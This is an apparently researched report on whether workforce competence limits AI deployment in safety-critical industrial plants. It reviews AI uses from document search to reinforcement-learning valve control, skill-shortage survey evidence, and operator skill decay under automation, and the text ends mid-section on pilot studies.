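# Workforce reskilling as a constraint on deploying AI in safety-critical industrial operations

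## Industrial operations, AI and the people who run them

Power stations, refineries, chemical works and electricity grids are safety-critical operations, meaning that the failure or misuse of their equipment can cause death, serious injury or major environmental harm. They need competent staff, who have demonstrated that they can do a task to a set standard in both normal and abnormal conditions. These operations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find documents, monitor machines, advise operators and, in a few places, adjust valves. Each use changes what some of the staff need to know. Companies can respond with reskilling, which means training existing staff for new tasks, including tasks that extend their current jobs. But the staff who need training also run the plant, so only some of them can be spared at once. This raises the concern that AI could arrive faster than plants can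 prepare their staff for it.

### One shift

In a refinery control room at night, a console operator monitors one part of the site from a desk with a bank of screens. Outside, field operators walk the units, reading local gauges, taking samples, listening for pumps that sound wrong and turning valves that have no motor. They and the console operator talk by radio, because the screens show only what the sensors measure. A shift supervisor is responsible for the whole crew. Mechanics, electricians and instrument technicians maintain the equipment, mostly by day with a few on call at night, and the engineers who study how the units perform work office hours. Staffing differs between plants and industries, but nearly all have console operators, field operators and maintenance workers.

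Automatic controllers, rather than the crew, make most of the minute-by-minute adjustments. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper on nuclear plants, describes a set of nested loops. In the innermost loop, a controller reads a measurement, such as the level in a tank, compares it with the level the operator wants and moves a valve to reduce the difference. Most such controllers use the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) formula, which responds to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. A distributed control system (DCS) runs these controllers across the plant and displays their readings on the console. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), software that coordinates several controllers. A safety system for emergency shutdown surrounds all of these layers. It contains interlocks, which are fixed rules that stop a pump or close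 a fuel valve when a measurement passes a limit.

Operators form the outer control loop. An alarm sounds when a measurement leaves its normal range, ideally early enough for operators to correct the problem before an interlock trips the equipment. Procedures set out the steps for start-up, shutdown and the upsets that engineers foresaw.

TotalEnergies' refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, shows how little time operators can have to act. Its delayed coker, a unit that uses high heat to break heavy oil residue into lighter products, needs a continuous supply of high-pressure steam. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that a boiler disturbance makes the pressure dip, which can trip a compressor and lead to a shutdown and flaring, the burning-off of gas that the unit can no longer handle. Before that happens, the console operator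 must quickly choose which less important equipment should lose its steam. Alarms do not always help, because in a big upset they arrive in floods, and operators then read them more as a pattern than as a list. According to Bye, the process industries have had this problem with alarm floods for decades.

If the operators fail, the safety system takes over, but only for the hazards its designers thought of. Bye argues that some design assumptions will always turn out false, and that people therefore have to stay in the loop for safety-related work round the clock.

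### Four uses of AI, from the desk to the valve

The most important thing about an AI system in a plant is how closely it is involved in running the equipment. Bye distinguishes systems inside the control loop from those outside it, where the loop includes every function that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including those performed by operators. People usually have time to check an answer from a system outside the loop, but may not if the system is inside it.

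Searching documents has the least influence. Plants keep decades of procedures, drawings and incident reports, and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, can search them quickly. According to Bye, the nuclear industry has used LLMs quite extensively over the last couple of years to search reports of past events. NIVA, a nuclear document assistant, is a similar tool. Examples from other industries that give a date tend not to name the company. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gathered 247 uses of AI for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), from the regulator's own staff and from a survey that ran from August to November 2024. Some firms used LLMs to answer health and safety queries in real time. One used GPT-4 to draft safety documents and said it was more than 90% accurate. Its managers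 checked the drafts and kept the tool out of high-risk operations.

That precaution makes sense because a search tool becomes part of the control loop once a control room operator asks it what to do about a live process upset. Bye points out that a model with 94% correct answers falls far short of nuclear process control requirements, which call for failure rates of around one in a million.

Fault prediction is a step closer to the equipment. Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when data suggest that it will soon fail, instead of at fixed intervals or after a breakdown. Equinor, the Norwegian oil and gas company, monitors more than 700 rotating machines this way with about 24,000 sensors, according to OE Digital's *Equinor’s AI Drive Yields $130M in Savings as Digitalization Advances* (2026). The Halden research project in Norway, where Bye works, was already using an early form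 of machine learning to check instruments in the 1990s. When the software predicts a worn bearing, it does not act on the equipment itself; an engineer reviews the forecast and a planner schedules the repair. The danger also develops more slowly, because a botched or missed repair can go unnoticed until it causes harm.

With decision support, software presents information or recommendations, and a person has only minutes to check them before deciding and acting. The Port Arthur refinery has been piloting one such system, Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, on its coker since October 2024. In January 2026 the refinery added alarm guidance, which now covers more than 300 tags (labels for individual measurements or devices). AI models produce the guidance offline from past alarms, events and plant drawings, and the refinery's experts approve it. An operator who gets an alarm can see what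 happened in earlier cases and which response worked best.

The pilot also forecasts the steam dips. Honeywell (2025) reported five events forecast, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. By June 2026 Thomas Klein, who works on process control at the refinery, was reporting warnings 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and said that operators had acted on at least two of them. Neither account gives the number of false alerts, which makes the successes hard to assess. Klein's team discarded a model that predicted drum levels in the coker with 75% accuracy, because the right moment to switch drums depends on conditions outside the model. A model of coke build-up in the heater tubes fared better, although it was also about 75% accurate, because its output closely matched what operators had seen.

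*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. The tool sets out evidence for and against several options, so the human operator has to choose among them rather than just accept or reject a single answer.

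In closed-loop control, software reads the measurements and adjusts the equipment itself, without a person making the routine decisions. PID controllers have always worked this way, but giving the job to a model that learned its own rules is new. The best-documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control had never worked well enough on this column, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. In August 2020 the plant's production team and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, began testing reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. They ran the trials on a simulator of the plant, where errors could do no harm.

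Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the later steps. Engineers examined the model's behaviour and retrained it when they found it hard to explain or saw no clear energy benefit. For six months, operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the model controlled the valves directly within fixed limits, with the ordinary alarms and interlocks still active and a way for operators to switch it off. In the terms used by Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, the operators moved from being "in the loop", where a human must approve each action, to being "on the loop", where a human supervises a running system and can interrupt it.

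The first run under direct control lasted 35 days from 17 January 2022, about 17 months after the project began, without a manual takeover or off-specification product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. At a conference in 2026, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that the model had been in routine use for more than four years with no model-related problems. He said it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

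All of this comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the magazine's coverage. More than four years of routine running is still a solid record, but it covers only one column and two valves, which Sakura's team picked because the task had a clear objective and useful data. A larger test is under way in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several AI agents that jointly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Initial results show 10–15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases), about 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions. In November 2026 Yokogawa added AI functions to the standard version of its main control system, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). That makes the software easier to buy but does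 not shorten the six months of operators checking valve settings.

The HSE collection is the nearest thing to a count of these uses. Writing health and safety documents made up 25.1% of them, control of plant and equipment 21.0% and predictive maintenance only 3.6%, while a third fitted no category. But "control" there includes vehicles, robots and drones, many answers came from construction and logistics, and the survey's questions focused more on health and safety, which may explain why maintenance looks so rare. Bye says that many industries, including nuclear, now use machine learning to monitor the condition of equipment. According to *AI on the fast track*, a report by Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, the risk-assessment company DNV had predicted in an earlier review for Havtil that document uses would come first, advice and predictive maintenance soon after, and control functions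 in the longer term. Adoption has roughly followed that order. In late 2026, document work and machine monitoring are common, AI recommendations are used in pilot projects and some control rooms, and closed-loop control by a learned model remains rare.

### Three sets of skills

"AI skills" is a loose phrase, and it covers abilities that different people need for different reasons.

Building and installing AI takes people who can clean sensor data, train and test models, and connect them to a control system without weakening it. A site needs few of these specialists and can borrow them from a supplier, as ENEOS Materials did from Yokogawa, but they also need to know the plant. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* warns of cases in which specialists without adequate knowledge of major accident risk developed the software. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead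 of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise on nuclear monitoring in which regulators, plant owners and technologists reached a similar view. They concluded that developers need an in-depth understanding of nuclear operations, and that nuclear workers need expertise in whatever AI tools their plant adopts. Plant engineers know the plant but start without AI skills. "I don't do AI. I do process control engineering," Klein said of his start at Port Arthur.

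Far more people have to work with AI and judge it, in effect everyone on every crew who may have to act on its output. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say these people must understand the physical system and how to control it, what the AI can and cannot do, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how one colleague's decisions affect another's. Little of this is computer science. An operator who gets a steam warning at Port Arthur has perhaps a quarter of an hour to decide whether to believe it, and a feel for how boilers behave helps more with that decision than knowledge of neural networks.

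Crews also need manual and diagnostic skills for when the AI fails or somebody switches it off. The staff at Yokkaichi regard this as a simple matter of stopping the AI and going back to normal DCS operation. But on this column, normal operation meant a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, and the software has done that job for more than four years. The fallback therefore works only as well as the crew can still do the job by hand. Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored will still be able to step in, and some of the HSE's respondents listed the loss of skills among the risks of AI. Hiring data scientists does not solve this problem, because a plant may employ excellent ones and still have nobody on the night shift who can hold the level manually.

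### Competence as a binding constraint

The limits on how much AI a plant can use include money, software, sensor data, regulators' approval and people. A limit is a binding constraint if easing it would change the outcome and easing the others would not. Staff competence is therefore a binding constraint when more trained staff would let a plant deploy more AI, or run the same AI more safely, but more money for software alone would not.

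Suppose a refinery has bought AI control for ten units but has crews competent to supervise it on only four. To use it safely on a fifth, the refinery needs another trained crew, not better software. If the managers wait for more crews, deployment on the other six units is delayed. If they switch on all ten anyway, six units will run with nobody who can reliably tell a good valve movement from a bad one. A count of installations would show full deployment and miss that risk. Spending on instructors, simulators and spare staff to cover for those in training can ease the constraint, but it works slowly.

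Even where skills are short, something else, such as poor data, may be what limits the use of AI. In a 2025 survey covered by IT Brief UK, a third of organisations said they lacked the in-house expertise to use AI effectively, but some of them may also have lacked usable data. Chambers and colleagues found that data quality and availability were the most frequent complaint, and that complaints about a lack of skilled people were also common. A plant with ten years of patchy sensor records would gain little from a better-trained crew until it fixed the records. Where the records are good and the software is available, the crew's skills are more likely to be the limit, especially if the law requires competent people to oversee the system, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk uses.

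## Evidence that skills are scarce and that the shortage slows AI

Skill shortages in industry are much better documented than their effect on AI deployment, and even the headline figures on shortages need careful interpretation. The two claims often appear together, but evidence of a shortage does not by itself show that the shortage delays AI. For example, a plant that is short of welders can still install AI on schedule, because welders have little to do with the installation.

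### Which workers are hard to find

The widest survey, reported in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Employment 2025*, covered 429 energy firms in 56 countries between 10 April and 10 June 2025. Of these firms, 58% reported shortages of labour or skills. About half had adjusted their hiring requirements over the previous year because they could not find qualified candidates. That may have meant accepting weaker skills, considering a wider range of people or offering training.

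The IEA also surveyed 213 workers and union representatives and 92 people who train energy workers. Its summary pools all three groups and says that more than half of over 700 participants reported critical hiring bottlenecks. The 58% figure is more useful because unions and trainers do not recruit plant staff. But it is not an estimate for safety-critical plants, because the sample ranges from mines and utilities to vehicle makers and energy-efficiency companies, and more than 60% of the firms had fewer than 250 employees. A small insulation contractor counts for as much as a refinery. Firms struggling to hire also have more reason to answer a survey about hiring. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest; according to IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions, the surveys for the 2026 edition closed on 15 May 2026.

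The shortages are mainly of applied technical workers, the IEA's term for technicians, skilled tradespeople, and plant and machine operators. These workers hold 54% of energy jobs, about twice their share of jobs in the wider economy. Skilled tradespeople are the scarcest. The report's list of jobs most in shortage includes electricians, power-line workers, welders, and plumbers and gas fitters, along with nuclear field engineers and chemical and process engineers.

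Plant operators are not on that list. The IEA's press release for the same report, *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025), names them among the roles in "especially short supply" but gives no figure. The statistical group of plant and machine operators is also very broad. It covers a third of all applied technical workers, few of whom work in a control room. The IEA therefore has good evidence that the people who maintain plants are scarce and some evidence that the engineers who would check an AI model against the process are too, but little evidence about control room operators beyond the mention in the press release.

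The shortage of maintenance workers is partly due to demand from outside the plants. According to the IEA, the shortage is worst in the parts of the energy sector that are building most, and close to 30% of the firms plan to rely more on contractors because they cannot recruit permanent staff. Contractors work for several industries, so a refinery that needs welders for a repair has to compete with construction sites for them. The IEA adds that heavier use of contractors may slow efforts to standardize training. This matters for AI because a contractor who comes for, say, a three-week shutdown is hard to train on one plant's fault-prediction software.

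### What the retirement ratios measure

According to the IEA report, the energy sector in advanced economies has 2.4 workers nearing retirement for every worker under 25. The IEA says nuclear power and electricity grids face more severe problems than other parts of the sector, yet the ratios it gives for them are lower, at 1.7 for nuclear and 1.4 for grids.

The most likely explanation is that the figures cover different parts of the world. The 2.4 ratio is for advanced economies only. In emerging and developing economies, where the workforce is younger, the ratio is about one or slightly less. The IEA doesn't give a region for the nuclear and grid ratios and lists them alongside an economy-wide average of 1.2, so they are probably global. For example, if advanced economies had 240 older energy workers and 100 young ones, and the rest of the world had 300 of each, the global ratio would be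 540 to 400, or 1.35. A global ratio of 1.7 for nuclear would then be well above the energy average, even though it is below 2.4.

The wording also varies. The older group is described in one place as workers within ten years of retirement and in another as workers aged 55 or above, which would include people still working at 68. The younger group is sometimes all workers under 25 and sometimes new entrants under 25. The press release describes retirements as "outnumbering new entrants" by 1.7 and 1.4 to 1, as if the ratios counted people leaving and joining.

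A workforce can have more than one worker aged 55 to 64 for each worker under 25 without shrinking, because the older group spans more years. Suppose a workforce stays the same size, with equal numbers at every age, and everyone joins at 20 and leaves at 65. It has ten years' worth of people aged 55 to 64 and five years' worth aged 20 to 24, so its ratio is 2, although one person joins for each one who leaves. If everyone joined at 18, the ratio would be 10 to 7, or about 1.4, which is the figure for grids. Later entry raises the ratio, so 2.4 is less alarming than it looks in an industry that hires many people after university or from other jobs.

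The nuclear, grid and economy-wide figures are safer to compare because their placement in the report suggests they share a definition. If they do, nuclear power has about 40% more older workers per young worker than the average industry, and grids have about 17% more. The IEA also projects that two-thirds of the people energy firms hire between now and 2035 will replace retirees. Unlike the age ratios, this projection covers people leaving and joining the industry, but it comes from a model and depends on how much energy infrastructure the world builds.

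At Port Arthur, the refinery's own experts approve the guidance that operators see when an alarm sounds. Retirement matters for AI because people with enough experience to do this are often near the end of their careers.

### Low pay, weak training or missing skills

Some labour economists doubt that such surveys measure a lack of skills. Peter Cappelli, of the Wharton School, reviewed the American evidence in *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages, and Skill Mismatches* (2015) and found little support for a general skills gap. He argues that employers often report missing skills when they are offering too little pay or expect schools and other companies to provide training that employers once provided.

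In *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing* (2017), Andrew Weaver and Paul Osterman tested whether American factories were short of skilled workers. They looked for jobs that stayed vacant for a long time rather than asking managers whether skills were short. About three quarters of the plants showed no sign of difficulty hiring production workers. Long vacancies were more common where the job required advanced reading or mathematics, but not where it required computer skills, and high-tech plants had no more trouble than the rest. The survey dates from the early 2010s, when American unemployment was still high and factories had little of today's AI. Even so, its results are a reason not to take managers' complaints about skill shortages at face value.

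The IEA's data partly fit this objection. Its 58% figure combines firms that cannot find the skills with firms that cannot fill the jobs, and the IEA notes that unattractive wages or conditions can leave jobs unfilled. Employers also gave uncompetitive pay as one reason. In 2025 wages rose by an average of 3.7% in oil and gas and 3.2% in nuclear power, but by only 0.8% in renewables, even though solar installers are on the list of scarce workers. Employers desperate for staff would presumably have raised pay faster.

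Many people with suitable training also work in other fields. Of the 4.3 million engineering graduates employed in the United States in 2023, only 1.7 million held engineering jobs. In Britain, 44% of newly employed engineering graduates went into mining, manufacturing, construction or utilities. The IEA calculates that the number of vocational graduates entering energy each year must grow by 43% by 2030 under governments' stated policies. But energy accounts for only 5% of industrial demand for such graduates, so training about 2% more would be enough if energy firms could attract the additional graduates. According to the IEA, energy firms would find it hard to take a larger share of today's graduates because other industries are also short of them and compete hard on wages.

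Some evidence also supports the charge of weak training. In late 2024 the consultancy EY surveyed 1,020 executives and employees in oil and gas, chemicals, and power and utilities. According to T&D World's *EY Survey Reveals Power & Utilities Workforce Faces Challenges in AI Readiness* (2025), 92% of energy companies planned to invest in digital technology, but only 27% were retraining existing staff to meet the coming demand. EY advises companies on this kind of change, so it benefits if the gap looks wide. Still, companies that retrain few of their own staff have little basis for blaming the labour market.

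The objection is weaker for jobs that take years to learn at one kind of plant. A refinery that raises its pay can attract an electrician from a building firm within weeks. If a nuclear plant raises its pay for experienced operators, most of those it attracts will come from other nuclear plants, and the industry will have no more than before. Nearly 60% of the nuclear companies in the IEA survey reported high or very high competition for skilled workers, and they named other nuclear firms among their rivals. These companies also estimated that their workers acquire 60% of the necessary skills on the job, so even if higher pay brought in more trainees, somebody would still have to train them.

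How a company can end a skills shortage that slows AI depends on the cause. A plant that pays too little to attract process engineers has nobody to check its AI models, just as if there were no engineers to hire, but it could solve the problem in a few months by paying more. If there are no qualified operators to hire, a plant has to wait for people to qualify.

### What employers call the obstacle to AI

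The claim that missing skills slow AI also rests largely on the IEA. Its April 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), calls the lack of digital skills the single largest barrier to greater adoption in the energy sector. This result comes from the same spring 2025 questionnaire as the earlier shortage findings, so it does not independently confirm them.

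The firms had to name the greatest barrier to adopting "AI and digital technologies" in their day-to-day operations. A lack of internal digital skills was the most common answer, but the published chart's scale stops at 40%, so most answers were something else. Other options included limited knowledge of what AI could do for the business, data protection, high cost, resistance to change, uncertain returns and missing digital infrastructure.

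"Inability to bring in AI talent" was a separate option and appears near the bottom of the chart. Firms evidently distinguished between their existing staff's skills and the difficulty of recruiting specialists, and saw their staff's skills as the bigger problem. If so, reskilling would help them more than hiring data scientists. But "digital skills" could mean anything from using a spreadsheet to testing a neural network, and a manager who ticked the box was probably not thinking about whether the night shift could spot a bad valve movement.

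The IEA's other measure is precise but covers the wrong people. From 2018 to 2024, people with AI skills were on average about 40% rarer in mining, oil and gas companies and utilities than in fields like technology, finance and education. The figure is based on LinkedIn members who list at least two AI skills or have held an AI job. This is a reasonable way to count developers, but it would miss an operator who has learned when to distrust a forecast of steam pressure.

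Nuclear companies answered differently from the energy sector as a whole. Just over 30 completed a separate questionnaire, and most named data protection, privacy and cybersecurity as the main obstacle to AI. The sample is tiny, but it comes from the industry with the strictest training rules. Either nuclear companies are confident that they could train their staff for AI, or security concerns stop most projects before training becomes an issue.

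Outside energy, the figure usually cited is that 40% of employers in manufacturing and finance see skills as the main barrier to adopting AI. That wording comes from the opening summary of *AI and skills*, a short policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The body of the brief, however, attributes the answer to employers that have not yet adopted AI, and says skills are their main reason for not doing so.

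Neither version matches the question the survey asked. According to the note under the brief's own chart, interviewers asked all employers, whether or not they used AI, if each item on a list had "ever been a barrier". The same chart in Capgemini's *AI and Work* gives 2,053 respondents, the entire sample of employers. So about 40% of all employers surveyed said a lack of skills had at some point been a barrier. Employers could name several barriers, and some of the 40% had presumably overcome this one and now use AI. Elsewhere the OECD ranks lack of skills second among the barriers in this survey, behind cost.

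*The impact of AI on the workplace*, by Lane, Williams and Broecke (OECD, 2023), reports the survey, which covered Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *AI 관련 사용자 및 노동자 대상 OECD 조사의 주요 결과*, Lane's article in a Korean labour journal, dates the fieldwork to January and February 2022. That was ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so a figure that still circulates in 2026 describes employers who had never used a modern chatbot. Banks and insurers are also a poor guide to chemical works, and manufacturing includes many factories where a mistake causes financial losses rather than deaths.

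### How the question changes the answer

The OECD's interviewers gave employers a list of four barriers: cost, skills, government regulation and not being convinced by the technology. Any other barrier was recorded as "other". The list left out poor data and cybersecurity, which rank first in several energy surveys. Skills came second, but might have ranked lower if those two had been listed.

Surveys by companies with a commercial interest show the same effect. *Powering Possible 2025* (2025), which Abu Dhabi's state oil company ADNOC produced with Microsoft, ranks a lack of skilled talent fourth among barriers, with 39%. That is almost the same percentage as in the OECD survey, where it ranked second. ADNOC's respondents could choose cybersecurity, which came first with 49%, as Power Technology reported, followed by data quality with 45% and then cost. The consultancy Capgemini asked energy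 and utilities leaders about barriers to their plans in general, and 66% named a lack of skilled talent.

| Survey | What it asked about | Most common answer | Lack of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, all energy firms (2025) | Greatest barrier to AI and digital technologies | Internal digital skills | First |
| IEA, nuclear companies (2025) | Biggest barriers to AI | Data protection, privacy and cybersecurity | Not first |
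| Lane and colleagues, manufacturing and finance (2022) | Whether each item had ever been a barrier to AI | Cost | Second, about 40% |
| ADNOC and Microsoft (2025) | Barriers to AI | Cybersecurity, 49% | Fourth, 39% |
| Capgemini, energy and utilities (2026) | Barriers in general, not only to AI | Supply chains, 68% | 66% |

Capgemini, the sponsor, concludes that companies should make better use of "global engineering capability, AI, and automation", all of which it sells, instead of relying only on local recruitment. That commercial interest does not make the 66% figure false, but the figure is about hiring in general, and quoting it as a barrier to AI misrepresents the question that was asked.

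Across these surveys, a lack of skills is usually among the most common complaints but seldom clearly the first. The ranking depends so much on the options respondents were given that it cannot show which barrier actually limits AI deployment.

### Barriers that training would not remove

Data problems are the most serious rival explanation for slow AI deployment. Spencer and colleagues describe records of demand, outages and equipment health as scattered across old computer systems and separate departments, often in poor condition and incompatible formats. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* (2026) attributes uneven progress at utilities and oil and gas companies to data limitations and organisational hurdles. Data was also the leading complaint in the British collection by Chambers and colleagues, which is closer to safety-critical work than most of these surveys.

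Old equipment is part of the reason. A model cannot learn from a pump that has no digital sensor, and only some of the equipment that could supply data to energy companies is connected. Spencer and colleagues estimate that about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10% to 15% of its gas meters are smart meters. A network company that wants to forecast local demand with AI has to install smart meters first, even if its control-room staff are well trained.

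Cybersecurity and compliance matter most where AI would be closest to the equipment. Grid operators are legally required to protect the systems that control the network, which limits data sharing and the use of AI models in real-time control. A utility could therefore be unable to connect such a model even if its operators were competent to supervise it.

Spencer and colleagues describe another obstacle, a financial one that managers rarely mention in surveys. In many countries, regulators let utilities earn an approved return on their capital spending. A new transformer counts toward the spending that earns this return, but software that extends the old transformer's life may not. If it doesn't, the utility has a reason to prefer the transformer even if the software would be cheaper for customers.

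These barriers overlap with a lack of skills, even though they appear as separate survey options. Whoever cleans the data needs to be able to tell a stuck sensor from a steady tank when a chart shows a flat line, so a plant that reports data problems as a barrier may be short of people who understand its data. "Limited knowledge of use cases" is itself a lack of knowledge. Companies can bring in outside help, but Spencer and colleagues point out that specialist AI firms often know little about energy markets and regulation.

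### Evidence other than opinions

Companies' actions are better evidence than their survey answers. Job advertisements offer one check, because a utility held back by a lack of AI skills would be expected to advertise for them. The IEA's *Power utilities need digital talent* (2024) used job postings to see which digital skills utilities wanted. Demand for data analysis, cloud computing and cybersecurity had grown quickly since mid-2021, but demand for machine learning and AI was "still at very low levels" (quoted from Energi Media's copy).

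This could mean that in 2024 few utilities had got far enough with AI to need the skills, in which case a shortage was not holding them back. They may instead have obtained the skills from suppliers, as ENEOS Materials did from Yokogawa. Or managers may not have known enough about AI to know whom to hire. The postings fit all three explanations, and they are now more than two years old. They also show nothing about operators, since a plant that trains its own crew to supervise AI does not advertise for that skill.

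The nearest evidence of actual delay comes from nuclear power. In the IEA's nuclear questionnaire, 46% of companies (about 14) said hiring difficulties had created operational bottlenecks. The main consequences were project delays, longer lead times and greater use of contractors. Some companies had to bring in workers from other regions, which raised costs by 10% to 20%. These companies were reporting what had already happened to them, so their answers are stronger evidence than general opinions about barriers.

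But the workers they lacked were mainly engineers, followed by project managers, electricians, and construction trades such as welders and pipefitters. These workers build and refurbish reactors. The delays show that a lack of skilled staff can hold up work at a nuclear company, but nothing in the answers connects the delays with AI. An AI project could plausibly be delayed in the same way if it needed the same engineers, since an engineer busy with a late refurbishment has no time to validate a model.

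A shortage of skilled workers can also speed up AI adoption. According to the IEA, Japanese companies are using AI for safety inspections and maintenance at nuclear plants because their workforce is shrinking. Some small firms in OECD surveys say that generative AI makes up for skills they lack. The IEA doubts that AI can relieve shortages much in the energy sector, where most of them are in manual jobs and today's AI does little to reduce the need for manual workers. Still, if plants with the worst shortages are also the keenest to buy AI, a simple comparison could show more AI where staff are scarcer, even if the lack of trained people delayed every one of those projects.

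Separating the two effects would require records from individual plants showing when the software and data were ready, when enough of the crew had qualified to use the system, and when it went into service. The IEA, the OECD and the consultancies surveyed companies as a whole, so their results cannot provide those dates. Some of the dates are available for the Yokkaichi project, but the six months in which operators checked the proposed valve settings both tested the model and taught the crew how it behaved. Even a good set of dates would therefore not show how much of the delay was spent waiting for the crew to learn the system.

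## How automation weakens operators' skills

A plant has to teach its crew to use an AI system and also maintain the manual and diagnostic skills the crew would need without it. The amount of training needed to maintain those skills depends on which ones people lose and how fast.

### From routine control to takeover

When operators ran the Yokkaichi column by hand, they adjusted the valves about 30 times in an eight-hour shift. They saw how the level responded to each adjustment and could make a better one about 15 minutes later. Now that an AI adjusts the valves, operators get this practice only when someone switches it off.

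Skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, takes weeks or months. Operators can lose awareness of what the plant is doing within a single shift, because they have less reason to keep track of it when they aren't making the decisions. Both losses contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people perform worse when they take over from automation.

Operators usually have to take over when a sensor has failed, the feed has changed or the software is behaving unexpectedly. They then have to work out which of these has happened while controlling the column's level by hand, which would be hard even for someone who did it regularly.

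### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked out this reasoning for process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her five-page paper presents an argument and doesn't report an experiment.

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which mostly means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

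Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. An operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may overshoot, overcorrect and make the process oscillate. It is then hard to tell whether the oscillations come from the original fault or from the operator's corrections.

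Operators who take over from automation also need knowledge of the process, which they recall more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge adds that they acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so they will mostly forget classroom theory taught without practical exercises. They also need to know the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to act at once on an automated plant has no time to do this.

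Monitoring does not maintain these abilities. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

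When an operator has to take over from an automated system, something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

She also knew of an automated plant where operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. Doing so at least kept them in practice. The Yokkaichi crew's calls asking whether they could stop the AI seem similar.

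The argument applies only where a person has to take over. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, Bainbridge recommends shutting it down automatically, as interlocks do for much of a refinery. Interlocks help less on an electricity grid, which has to keep running, or in a long upset that never reaches a trip limit. The rest of the argument depends on claims about memory and attention that other researchers have tested.

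### How fast people forget

The standard figures on how skills fade without practice come from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis that pooled 178 results from about 50 articles. In a typical experiment, researchers trained and tested people, then tested them again after a period without practice. The loss was measured in standard deviations, which compare it with the ordinary spread of scores. There was no loss within the first day, but after more than a year the loss was 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations.

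The reported finding that the average person performs at less than 92% of the earlier level after a year greatly understates the loss. If the scores follow a bell curve, the measured effect size means that the average person after a year would score below about nine in ten of the people who had just finished training.

However, the figure for a year comes from only three results, and the losses did not grow steadily with time. They averaged 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks but 0.65 after one to three months, presumably because the experiments at each interval used different tasks. Half of the results came from breaks of a week or less, and 88% came from laboratories. More data support the comparison between types of task. Cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, showed a loss of 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks.

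A larger update, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports. Without practice, people had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when tested on accuracy, and after about 13 months when tested on speed. All the skills involved movement, so these figures may not apply to diagnosing a fault from a screen.

Studies closer to working life report smaller losses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, puts the average loss at 0.38 standard deviations and found no clear linear relationship between loss and time. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) listed chemical operators, along with astronauts and army riflemen, as groups in which researchers had seen procedural skills decay. For many tasks, this took only a few weeks. But these findings can't reliably predict how long a refinery operator's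 skills will last.

All these studies also measured what happens when people completely stop using a skill. An operator on an automated plant still reads the screens, answers alarms and occasionally steps in, which might slow the loss of skill.

### Hand skills and diagnosis in pilots

Airline pilots fly often but leave most of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that follows the route.

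The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well, although Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as somewhat rusty. The researchers had 16 pilots fly an arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer. Only two said they ever practised this. The pilots strayed off course on one of 48 occasions. They missed an assigned speed on seven of 48, compared with four of 48 when the autopilot was flying.

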